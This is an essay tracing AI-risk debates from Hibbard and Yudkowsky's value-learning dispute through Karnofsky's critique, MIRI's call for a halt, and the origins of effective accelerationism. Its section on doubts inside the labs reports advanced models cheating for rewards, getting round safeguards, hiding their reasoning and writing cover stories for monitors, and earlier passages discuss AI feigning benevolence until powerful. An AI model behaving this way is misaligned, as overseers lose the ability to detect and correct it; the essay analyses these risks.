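Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought engineers could use familiar learning methods to build a machine that cared about people. In his proposal, published in 2001, simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what they had learned into a more powerful machine as its permanent values, so that human happiness rewarded it and unhappiness punished it. This second machine would learn to predict what makes people happy, and its basic emotion would be unconditional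 love for all humans.

On the SL4 list in May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that such a machine could satisfy itself with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He said it would seem to work until it was strong enough to replace the humans. In a book chapter he circulated in 2006, he changed the mannequins to microscopic smiling faces that filled the galaxy. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this a contradiction because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny drawing from a human face. He accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

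Yudkowsky replied that the machine could easily tell people's smiles from microscopic smiley faces, but the danger was that it might still class them together. If its training examples contrast smiling people with cats, boats and frowns, a rule that accepts only people's smiles fits them no better than a rule that accepts anything shaped like a smile. The examples can't determine which rule the machine learns, because nobody showed it a microscopic face while it was weak. Greater intelligence would not help, since the machine would be applying its own rule correctly.

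Yudkowsky illustrated the problem in *Magical Categories* with a story that he said might not be true. Army researchers train a program to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it passes their tests but fails when the Pentagon tries it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the program had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky also counted the possible rules for sorting pictures into smiles and everything else. A black-and-white picture 256 dots on a side has 65,536 dots, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them. Each new labelled picture rules out half of the remaining rules, but after any practical number of examples an astronomical number remain.

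In 2004 Hibbard changed his design so that the machine would keep relearning what happiness is, and people's agreement would correct it. Yudkowsky answered that the machine might then manufacture things that resembled people saying yes. In 2006 Hibbard proposed further safeguards. The machine would count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it had no reason to kill the miserable, and would average happiness across people, so that it gained nothing by creating more people. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging the deckchairs on the *Titanic*, because each safeguard still used words whose meaning the machine had to learn from examples.

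Yudkowsky was right that a machine can, without contradiction, know exactly what its makers meant and still pursue something else. But the huge number of possible rules does not show that failure is likely. If it did, no learning program would ever recognise a face it had not seen before, and Hibbard could point to programs that did. They succeed because they favour some rules over others, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. People have to find out, for each kind of machine, how closely its preferences among rules match those of its makers. As Yudkowsky objected, they may find out too late if the rule a machine learns differs from the intended one only in cases that a weak machine never meets.

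Hibbard had no quarrel with putting people first or with designing for safety. He thought the design problem was much easier than Yudkowsky did.

### Ray Kurzweil and merging with the machines

Ray Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines, so he did not picture a separate superintelligence that might turn on humanity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolated long-term trends in technology and predicted machines with human-level intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity around 2045. He expected people to add artificial parts to their bodies and brains, eventually including microscopic robots that linked their neurons to computers. In time the artificial part of each mind would do most of the thinking, but he would still call the result human. If change comes this way, people can live with each addition before choosing the next, and they keep their values as they change. Kurzweil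 thought AI could do harm, but he doubted that any technical safeguard would contain a greater intelligence, and he put more trust in an open society whose values its machines would absorb.

Outsiders often confused Yudkowsky and Kurzweil. The journalist John Horgan admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that his 2008 interview went badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. The institute wanted to correct this impression. "We are not Kurzweil", Muehlhauser told Goertzel, explaining that its claims did not depend on Kurzweil's curves. Goertzel replied that anyone who expects a Singularity this century needs some argument of that kind.

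Muehlhauser agreed with Goertzel that people could improve themselves by merging with technology. But AI may arrive before they can, because Kurzweil's robots have to work safely inside a living brain. That obstacle had led Yudkowsky in 2000 to expect AI first. Merging also doesn't remove the problem of values. If the artificial part does nearly all of a person's thinking, its designers still have to give it the same goals as the person.

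### Hugo de Garis and the war over godlike machines

Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains in Japan and later in China, shared much of Yudkowsky's fear but was willing to take the risk. *The Artilect War* (2005) predicted that humanity would divide over whether to build "artilects" (artificial intellects), machines trillions of times more capable than people. "Cosmists" would regard creating these godlike minds as humanity's highest purpose, while "Terrans" would not accept even a small risk that the machines might exterminate everybody. The Terrans would have to strike before the machines could defend themselves, and the Cosmists, knowing this, would arm. De Garis expected the war to kill billions. He was torn, but counted himself a Cosmist.

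The Cosmists' case has some force if a mind's worth grows with its abilities. One artilect might then matter more than all of humanity, and it would be somewhat provincial to forbid it forever for the sake of a single species. Yudkowsky came close to this view in 2000, when he was willing to let something better wipe out humanity. By 2008 he no longer assumed that a more capable mind would be better in any way a human could care about. For example, a machine could be capable enough to cover the galaxy with smiling faces, which nobody would call a higher purpose.

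De Garis's forecast of war depends on two sides that understand the stakes and choose to fight. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong danger to focus on. He complained to Hanson that people kept asking him about terrorists building an AI, when well-meaning projects would go wrong by default. Hanson, however, gave him a warning much like de Garis's, that many people would regard any attempt to build a machine that took control of the world as an act of war against them, however kind its makers' intentions.

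The table compares the critics' positions with the four claims behind Yudkowsky's case. "Not disputed" means only that a critic did not contest the claim in these arguments.

| | Takeoff will be sudden | Superintelligence will by default be indifferent to humans | People can design a safe one in advance | Human survival comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | Denied: expected a surge without a sudden break | Not disputed | Doubted: people learn by acting | Accepted |
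| Goertzel | Doubted: expected a gradual approach to human level | Doubted, for a machine that people raise with care | Denied, if "safe" means proved safe | Accepted |
| Hanson | Denied that one project could outrun the world | Not disputed: relied on law and trade to protect people | Not disputed: objected to one group taking control | Expected people to survive, but accepted that values would change |
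| Hibbard | Not disputed | Denied, for a machine that learns to value human happiness | Accepted, and thought it easier than Yudkowsky did | Accepted |
| Kurzweil | Denied: expected people to merge with machines step by step | Denied: machines would be part of people and share their values | Doubted that technical safeguards would hold | Accepted, but counted largely artificial people as human |
| De Garis | Not disputed | Accepted as a serious risk | Denied | Denied |

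## How did the safety branch move from building AI to calling for a stop?

Goertzel, Hanson and the other critics were arguing with people who still intended to build a superintelligence. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), the Singularity Institute announced that it would start programming as soon as it had the money, and it wanted to finish before some careless rival did. In 2002 Yudkowsky decided to write no code until he was certain it was safe, but this only postponed the work. The institute took more than twenty years to move from its 2001 plan to its present demand that everyone stop, and for most of that time it regarded a ban as hopeless.

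### A theory for other builders

By 2010 the institute had scaled back its ambitions. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), written on the institute's behalf, said it was too small to do all the necessary research and wanted others to start. Computer scientists could look for programs that rewrite themselves without changing their goals. Economists could model the growth of AI, and others could study how to avoid an arms race won by whoever was most willing to trade safety for speed.

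They warned that a superintelligence indifferent to people might take all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for some purpose of its own, and that an unsafe one might imitate benevolence until nobody could destroy it. They were hopeful because they thought a machine that began with good goals, and could foresee the effects of changing itself, would keep those goals. Their analogy was that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed. The builders' task was therefore to choose the right goals at the start.

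Yudkowsky and his colleagues gave little space to the option of not building AI at all. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had called for global restrictions in 2000. They answered that a well-designed AI could help eradicate diseases and avert nuclear war, and that these benefits, along with the competitive advantage, would make a restrictive treaty "difficult to enforce".

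They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed a new insight, and that by the time someone had it, there might be more than enough computers to run the AI. If so, inspectors would have no scarce hardware to monitor. AI has since come to depend on specialised chips and large data centres, which makes a treaty easier to enforce than it looked in 2010 but doesn't make governments more willing to sign one.

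### Thiel, the Summits and LessWrong

Research was only a small part of what the institute did in these years. At a meeting in October 2013, its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, said that for most of its history it had been busy with strategy, building a community and training people to reason better (transcript in Open Philanthropy, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2014).

Yudkowsky built much of the community through his writing. From 2006 he wrote a long series of posts on reasoning, morality and AI, known as the Sequences, mostly for *Overcoming Bias*, the blog he shared with Hanson. The Sequences led to the forum LessWrong. Also in 2006, the institute helped to found the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that it ran until 2012. The conference covered AI, robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine, and much of the programme would have appealed to the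 Extropians. It received funding from Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people.

In February 2011, the institute's representatives told GiveWell, an organisation that assesses charities for donors, that Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were their biggest endorsers (GiveWell 2011). Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas. He found none and became a donor. His search was limited, since Hanson, who had published his objections in 2008, lived in Virginia. In another conversation that year, which GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn said the Summit was valuable for spreading these ideas. He also wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it departed from its expected behaviour.

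Tallinn supported the institute because he believed its argument. Thiel's reasons are less clear. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, had watched Thiel speak at Summits and concluded that he wanted innovation in general to go faster, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI will be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky suspected that Thiel liked the Summit, or ambitious technology, more than the theory of Friendly AI. Thiel's later opinions fit this guess. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of them on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers), says he believes AI is the only promising way out of stagnation. So some of the money that built up the safety camp probably came from someone who did not share its main fear.

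### Karnofsky's critique

In June 2010, on the blog of GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky called it a shame that many people laughed off the risks of AI, and he planned to attend that year's Summit. But he did not consider the institute a good use of a donor's money. He gave his full reasons in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

He began by supposing that the institute had a design for a Friendly AI and an apparently airtight argument that it was safe, and that a hundred of the world's ablest experts had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster at more than 90 per cent if someone switched the machine on. The programmers might have written down the wrong values, or the right values with consequences nobody had foreseen, or the machine might have a flawed model of the world. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when people cannot test and correct them,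 and that this one amounted to "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

He thought a powerful AI would be safer if it were built as what he called a tool, like Google Maps, which scores many routes and shows the driver the best one but does not drive the car. Tools and agents both use data to calculate which action would produce the most of some quantity. A tool then reports and explains that action, while an agent carries it out. He argued that nearly all existing software worked as a tool, and that a tool has no motive to deceive its user. A very intelligent tool could even help people solve the problem of Friendliness, which would make most earlier work on the subject unnecessary.

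His last major objection was that the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to general intelligence. He expected specialised programs to overtake people in one field after another and to change the world so much that theories written in advance would be useless. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless.

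Multiplied together, his two figures give Friendliness theory less than a one per cent chance of both mattering and working. One per cent of the seven billion people then alive is still 70 million, and the institute's supporters often told Karnofsky that such stakes justified a donation even at a tiny chance of success. He compared this to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so enormous that even a minute chance he is honest seems to justify handing it over. Although one in a hundred is not minute, a donor needs to know the chance that a particular gift to the institute will change the outcome, which is far smaller and which nobody could estimate. Karnofsky noted that the institute's leading figures also rejected the argument from tiny probabilities.

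In his first reply, Yudkowsky wrote that calling a program a tool does not make it much easier to get the mathematics right, and that "safe math is rare and hard" whatever the program is for. Another reader observed that users might not understand a plan complicated enough to be worth having, and so could cause a disaster by following it. A third, a system administrator, described how he automated his own work. He wrote a program that answered a question, and once it answered reliably, he let it act without asking him. Companies have since done much the same with language models, selling them first as chatbots and then as agents that carry out tasks. Karnofsky was right that powerful AI could come as a tool, but its makers had good commercial reasons to turn it into an agent.

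His doubts about Friendliness theory also applied to the institute's plan to help other builders. Using the theory would slow a project down, and he argued that a builder greedy or reckless enough to release an untested agent would not accept the delay, so the theory would mainly help people who were already careful. The institute itself had said that competition would defeat a treaty, and the same competition would discourage builders from using its theory.

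Karnofsky also criticised the organisation harshly, writing that it had few achievements and that he saw no evidence its staff were as unusually rational as they seemed to think. He enjoyed the Sequences, but compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which do not prove that their author can play. Muehlhauser, who had run the institute for only a few months, agreed with most of this criticism. He said that when he took over he phoned the institute's advisers, and most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the institute and had hoped in vain that others would manage it.

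Karnofsky's first objection was that even the best possible team would probably fail, because it would have to get everything right without a trial run. The institute later came to think much the same about everyone now trying to build AI. But it concluded that they should stop, whereas Karnofsky had wanted people to build tools and learn from them.

### The meeting of October 2013

In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and put most of its effort into mathematics. Muehlhauser gave several reasons: nobody else was doing the technical work, technical work attracted more capable people and more academic interest than strategy did, and other groups had taken over the rest. One of these groups was Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

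That October Karnofsky brought two sceptical researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, to question Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky told them that civilisation was not dealing with the problem by itself, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". Karnofsky asked whether the work was likely to make AI turn out well, and whether MIRI was reaching the right people. Yudkowsky said that a Friendly AI did not have to come from "MIRI's basement", but it would have to come from a project far more worried about safety than any that existed then. He had never had much hope of handing useful results to a random project that was about to destroy the world. The institute had offered three years earlier to start research for others to continue, but he still thought the theory would save people only if the builders had worked with it from the beginning.

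The argument then turned to what kind of AI people would build. Muehlhauser thought the easiest route to general intelligence was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower programs, which is close to what happened. Yudkowsky was willing to put a well-understood learned component, such as a vision system, inside a Friendly AI. But he became "much gloomier" about a large system already built by such methods, because he doubted that anyone could add the right goals afterwards. Steinhardt thought this was a matter of degree, and that more safety research would let builders add safety later. Amodei wasn't convinced that an AI made from components nobody fully understood would necessarily be dangerous.

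Steinhardt also asked why testing could not show that an AI was safe. Yudkowsky compared testing to drawing items from a barrel. If a thousand items have worked and the next comes from the same barrel, he would give it less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. A standard rule for someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate puts that chance at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes, or 1/1002 here. But the rule works only while the barrel stays the same. A machine that has become much more intelligent, or has rewritten part of itself, is in a situation its makers never tested, so they can't use the rule to estimate its chance of failing from their earlier successes.

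Such tests still provide some evidence, but how much depends on how different the new situation is, and people will not know how large that difference is for a superintelligence until they have built it. Yudkowsky's later despair follows fairly directly from his view of testing and design. Within ten years the leading companies were building general systems by machine learning and trying to correct their behaviour afterwards, the order he had said would make him gloomy.

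MIRI meanwhile became one small part of a larger field. Muehlhauser had been using a draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for a reading group. The book came out in 2014 and brought the argument to people who would never have read the Sequences. Effective altruists also took up the argument, partly under Yudkowsky's influence, as The Spectator's *The end is nigh* noted. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, began funding MIRI in 2016, four years after Karnofsky had advised donors not to fund it.

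### Did the safety camp speed up the race?

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman added that Yudkowsky had got many of his colleagues interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), had helped the London laboratory DeepMind get funding when the subject was far from respectable, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reproduced the post, took it as a counter-attack, since Yudkowsky had been predicting that Altman and his rivals would kill everybody. The post is good evidence of what influenced Altman and his colleagues, which he knew at first hand, but he was in no position to know who had done most to speed up AI.

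*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist, to Thiel in 2010. Hassabis and two colleagues wanted to build an AGI, and all three had some connection with Yudkowsky. Hassabis had been one of the world's best young chess players and knew that Thiel loved the game, so he used chess to start the conversation at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house. Thiel and his firm soon invested £1.4 million in DeepMind, making him its first major investor. According to LittleSis, the two men met at Yudkowsky's conference instead. Both accounts can be true if the party took place around the time of the conference, and in either case the contact came through the institute's circle.

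It is harder to say what would have happened without the introduction. Hassabis said he had prepared for the meeting for a year, so he would probably have found another way to reach Thiel or someone like him. But few people then wanted to finance such a project. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, Thiel was comfortable doing so partly because it was unfashionable. By late 2012 he thought DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream to invest more. Thiel would have been hard to replace in 2010, but easy to replace two or three years later.

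The surge of money that began in 2012 also had a source that did not depend on Yudkowsky or the Summits. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students published a paper on a neural network that recognised common objects with surprising accuracy. Metz and colleagues describe how the three then auctioned their services. DeepMind dropped out early and Microsoft later, and Google won at $44 million while Baidu was still bidding. Large companies would have been spending heavily on machine learning by the middle of the decade even without DeepMind, though perhaps with less interest in general intelligence.

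Fear of AI contributed more directly to the founding of OpenAI. Hassabis told Elon Musk, who hoped to escape the Earth's dangers by settling Mars, that superintelligent machines might follow people there. Musk had not thought of this, and soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the work. He boasted about the investment to Larry Page of Google, which may have helped prompt Google to buy DeepMind in 2014. The following year, Musk and Page argued at a party about whether AI would destroy humanity. Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete and the best to win, and he called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans. Musk was convinced that Page was wrong, and he was angry about losing DeepMind, so he helped found OpenAI in late 2015.

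In 2021, Amodei and about fifteen engineers and scientists left OpenAI, which they thought had become too commercial, and founded Anthropic to build AI under tighter controls. The founders of all three laboratories believed that they understood the danger and would be more careful than others, but each new laboratory gave the existing ones another rival. According to *Book review*, OpenAI hurried out ChatGPT in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Mallaby writes that ChatGPT's success removed the incentive to go slowly.

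Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. His reviewer is not convinced, and points out that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China are today have agreed to limit nuclear weapons. Hassabis had hoped to avoid a race by gathering the best researchers in a single project. Musk and Altman ended that hope for reasons that the reviewer thinks had nothing to do with China.

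The safety camp sped up the race, though probably by a few years at most, since the chips, the data and Hinton's methods came from elsewhere. It may also have affected who leads the race. If Yudkowsky had kept quiet, the leading laboratories might have belonged to companies whose managers had never thought about extinction. Suppose having worried founders in charge lowers the chance of catastrophe by *c*, their rivalry brings superintelligence forward by *t* years, and each lost year of safety research would have lowered the chance by *r*. The camp did good on balance if *c* is greater than *rt*. With *c* at 5 percentage points and *r* at 2, two years of acceleration would be worth accepting and three would not. MIRI thinks none of the companies is on course to avoid catastrophe, so it considers *c* close to zero and any acceleration a loss. People who join a laboratory to make it safer usually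 assume *c* is large.

### From doubting a ban to demanding one

As late as 2016 Yudkowsky did not believe that governments could hold AI back for long. When Horgan asked him in a Scientific American interview what he would do as king of the world, he imagined a Manhattan Project on an island, with salaries to match the best hedge funds, where researchers could work on AGI together without publishing results that brought the end of the world closer. They would still face an unknown deadline, and he did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI "for very long on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". He also said he had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had come to mean too many incompatible things.

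According to MIRI's own history, its leaders became more concerned in 2017 that superhuman AI might arrive fairly soon, and they added engineering projects to their mathematical research. By 2020 they had concluded that neither their own research nor the field's was likely to succeed in time, and they turned to "chasing what scraps of hope remained". ChatGPT then drew public attention to the danger. In a March 2023 article in *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the largest training runs. MIRI moved much of its effort from research to public communication, and its staff began to appear at major political forums. In 2024 it expanded the team that addresses policymakers and the public, and started a programme on technical AI governance.

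Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title states the book's thesis, which applies even to careful builders. That year MIRI's governance team drafted an international agreement to prevent the "premature creation" of superintelligence and began research on an "Off Switch" for AI development. MIRI now states on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", that the default outcome is human extinction, and that the only reasonable response is to stop developing AI altogether until someone solves the alignment problem. Alignment is the current name for what Yudkowsky had called Friendliness.

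The 2010 paper had treated a treaty as too hard to enforce, and no government has since shown that one would be easy. The change was mainly in MIRI's estimate of whether researchers could finish the theory in time. A doubtful treaty looks like a distraction if they have a good chance, but even a treaty with a one-in-ten chance of holding is the better choice if they have almost none. Yudkowsky had reasoned this way in 1999, when he thought a nanotechnological war would almost certainly kill everyone and so was willing to build an AI almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile. Both arguments depend on disaster being nearly certain. Someone who puts the danger from AI at 10 per cent has to weigh the harms of a halt, including the cures it would delay and the power governments would need to enforce it.

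MIRI's condition for ending the halt is also vague. Somebody would have to decide that the alignment problem had been solved, and if Yudkowsky is right that good behaviour in a weak machine is little evidence of good behaviour in a strong one, testing could not show that it had been. The halt might then last until someone found a proof, which Goertzel, for one, thinks is impossible. MIRI can answer that a long wait is far better than extinction, but it is asking governments to agree to a pause whose length nobody can estimate.

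### Doubts inside the companies

By late 2026 some of the people building the most powerful systems had come to similar conclusions. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article published on 24 November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

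The sources gave two technical reasons. The first comes from reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve these models. A model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests, and as it becomes more capable it also gets better at earning rewards by cheating, which can include getting round its safeguards. The second is that the most advanced models sometimes hide the written reasoning that developers have relied on to catch dangerous plans, or write a "cover story" to satisfy whoever is monitoring them. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had warned in 2010 of machines that would imitate benevolence until they were powerful. The behaviour Mills describes weakens one of the main ways of finding out whether a model has such a plan. It does not prove that the model has one, since a model can learn to hide its reasoning simply because hiding it earned rewards.

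The article cannot establish how common these doubts are, because two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff of two large companies, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. It is better evidence that the debate is serious, because neither company denied it. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed training one recent model to improve security.

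One proposal under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products in science, mathematics and other fields. This resembles the closed island that Yudkowsky imagined in 2016, except that the island would have no competitors or customers. The proposal would protect the public from misuse of the models, but Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The companies would still be using the models, and a model that its makers cannot control is dangerous to everybody wherever it runs.

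## Do today's accelerationists descend from the Extropians?

The best-known opponents of a halt to AI call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc, and want AI and most other technology to develop as fast as possible. Their movement began on Twitter in 2022, sixteen years after the Extropy Institute closed. Max More regards e/acc as an offshoot of his own movement. In a 2024 summary that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he wrote of its "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism". The founders of e/acc credited the English philosopher Nick Land.

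Similarity alone does not prove that today's accelerationists descend from the Extropians, because both movements may have learned from the same third party, or the Extropians may have recognised themselves in the newer movement only afterwards. Better evidence would be people who belonged to both movements, texts that accelerationism's founders took from the Extropians, or ideas the founders could hardly have found anywhere else.

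### Nick Land and the Warwick group

In the 1990s Land led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) at the University of Warwick, which lasted until 2003 according to Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023). The critic Mark Fisher, the writer Sadie Plant and the musician Steve Goodman belonged to its circle. They mixed philosophy with jungle music, the occult and eventually, as Spike Art Magazine puts it, "a lot of amphetamines". They saw capitalism and technology as a single system with positive feedback, in which markets pay for machines, the machines make the markets richer and faster, and richer markets pay for better machines. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion has the same form, but Land's version involves the whole economy and needs no designer.

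For Land, accelerating meant letting the process run until it had left human beings behind, and he did not promise that people would benefit. According to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, he expected the postwar order to collapse and an uncontrollable digital superintelligence to bring runaway growth, a steep social hierarchy and the rule of a force he called "technocapital". The academic Benjamin Noys, a critic of these ideas, coined the word "accelerationism" for them in 2008. Writers on the left then adopted the word for their hope that technology could move society beyond capitalism. *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025) dates their first manifesto to 2013.

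Land moved to China and adopted the anti-democratic politics of Curtis Yarvin, an American who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes how both men found readers in the American technology industry. After the 2016 presidential election, the public and politicians turned on the industry, and some of its members looked to Land and Yarvin to explain what had gone wrong with the country. The word "accelerationism" became familiar in those circles around that time.

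Today's accelerationists might descend indirectly from the Extropians through Land, if he learned from them. The newsletter Ecstatic Integration calls his accelerationism "a nihilist version of Californian Extropianism". The comparison is apt, but the two groups were active in the same years and both drew on science fiction, so Land could have reached his views without reading More.

### Four accounts on Twitter

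E/acc grew out of late-night audio conversations on Twitter among five to twenty people. In March 2023, two of the founders described its origins in a discussion with the investor Marc Andreessen and others, roughly transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Four pseudonymous accounts were involved in starting it, Beff Jezos, bayeslord, Zesty (who thought of the name) and Swarthy (who wrote the original post). The name is a joke about effective altruism, whose followers the group enjoyed mocking along with everyone else they considered "hall monitors". Beff Jezos announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022 and later admitted that the announcement was partly a provocation.

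In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing and had founded Extropic, an AI hardware company. Verdon had told the March audience that he came to these ideas through physics. Many physicists expect the universe to run out of usable energy eventually, which for a time had persuaded him that nothing mattered. Studying the forces that had produced life and intelligence changed his mind. He mentioned once having "some sort of cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent", but he did not include any Extropians in his account of how e/acc began.

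Bayeslord remembered a different starting point, Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom asked what could prevent disaster if some future invention let almost anyone destroy civilisation. Bayeslord read the paper as recommending a world government with total surveillance, though Bostrom discussed such measures without simply endorsing them. Bayeslord also thought the people who worried about AI were gaining enough money and influence to try something similar.

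The founders also adopted Land's idea of the machine but changed its meaning. In the same conversation, Andreessen gave his own version of Land, in which the intelligence explosion really began three or four hundred years ago, when science, technology and financial markets came together and economic growth took off. He described a company as already a crude AI made of people and machines, and said engineers are now building AI "the real way". Andreessen added that Land saw mankind as enslaved to this process. Another speaker replied that for e/acc the machine "keeps giving", and Andreessen agreed, saying "It's actually good." Land had given the founders no reason to think the process was good, and they looked for one in physics.

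### The argument from thermodynamics

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out the argument on 10 July, two months after the launch. It starts from free energy, the part of a system's energy that can still do work. Petrol contains a lot of it, but after an engine burns the petrol, only waste heat remains. This increases entropy, or disorder, which by the second law of thermodynamics never decreases in a system that exchanges nothing with its surroundings. Living things stay orderly by consuming free energy and giving off heat, so they add to the disorder around them. Prisco (2024), in *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)*, compares them to a messy teenager, whose room becomes untidy much faster than it would if it were empty.

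Verdon and bayeslord wanted more than this, and took it from the physicist Jeremy England. His starting point is an equation that compares any process with the same process run backwards. Let *Q* be the heat that the process gives off, *T* the temperature of the surroundings, and *k* a constant that converts temperature into energy. Then

probability of the process ÷ probability of its exact reversal = e^(*Q*/*kT*)

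The quantity *kT* is roughly the energy of one molecule's random jostling. A process that releases ten times that much heat is e^10, or about 22,000, times likelier than its reversal. If a clump of matter receives a steady supply of energy and keeps changing shape at random, the changes that absorb a lot of energy and release it as heat will rarely reverse. England suggested that the clump may therefore drift, without being designed, into shapes that are good at absorbing energy from that particular source. He called this dissipative adaptation.

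Verdon and bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. In their account, life copies itself because more copies use more energy, and intelligence finds new sources of energy. They describe firms and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources to the organisms that use them best. They conclude that anyone who builds AI, or helps civilisation spread to other stars, is following the "will of the universe".

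The equation does not support a claim this strong. It compares a process only with its own reversal and does not rank all possible futures by the heat they produce, because some are far harder for matter to reach than others. A dry log can lie in a shed for fifty years, although a fire would turn its free energy into heat within an hour. The second law gives the direction in which entropy changes but does not require it to rise as fast as possible. England may still be right about clumps of matter, but extending his theory from molecules to corporations is an analogy. Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, calls the theory "novel but contested".

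The case against regulation depends on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to its variance in fitness. The same arithmetic applies to firms. Suppose half of a country's output comes from firms that stay the same size and half from firms that grow by 10 per cent a year. Average growth is 5 per cent in the first year and 5.24 per cent in the second, because the growing firms now have a larger share. If half the firms instead shrink by 10 per cent a year and the other half grow by 20 per cent, again starting with equal output, average growth rises from 5 per cent to 7.14 per cent. Verdon concluded that regulators who suppress variance slow everyone down. He admitted that variance also brings "more potential for downside".

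But the average improves only because the successful firms survive to replace the failed ones. If one firm's mistake can destroy all the others, more variance makes that mistake more likely, and nobody would be left to learn from it. The safety and acceleration camps disagree about whether superintelligence is this kind of danger, so neither can use Fisher's theorem to settle the dispute.

Even if the physics were right in every detail, it would not follow that anyone ought to help the process along. A reader of the *Notes* illustrated this with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body return to the soil. The nutrient cycle is real, but it gives the doctor no reason to withhold treatment. Some of e/acc's supporters reply that fighting the universe is futile, but if so, nobody needs to assist it either. If people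 can slow the process, as the founders fear regulators will, then the physics does not settle how fast to go, and those who want to go faster need some other reason.

Beff's *Notes* gives another reason. The founders want "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to spread to the stars, and they think it must move out of biological bodies to get there. This is an ordinary value judgement that many people share, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. It does require the machines to be conscious, whereas machines that felt nothing could capture a star's energy just as well. The founders dismiss this worry by arguing that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out in competition with conscious ones. Nobody knows whether that is true, and if it is false, fulfilling the universe's supposed will might leave no one to enjoy the result.

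### Extropy and the will of the universe

More also borrowed his central word from thermodynamics, but *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) describes extropy as a metaphor for whatever contributes to human flourishing, not "a real entity or force." An Extropian who found that some kind of growth made people's lives worse would therefore have a reason to oppose it, unlike someone who takes the will of the universe literally.

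| | More's Extropians | Land | The founders of e/acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why intelligence and technology should grow | They help people flourish | The process is unstoppable, and its inhuman outcome is welcome | The universe tends that way, and consciousness should spread |
| Who should steer | Individuals, through voluntary arrangements | Capital itself | Competing firms and groups, with little central control |
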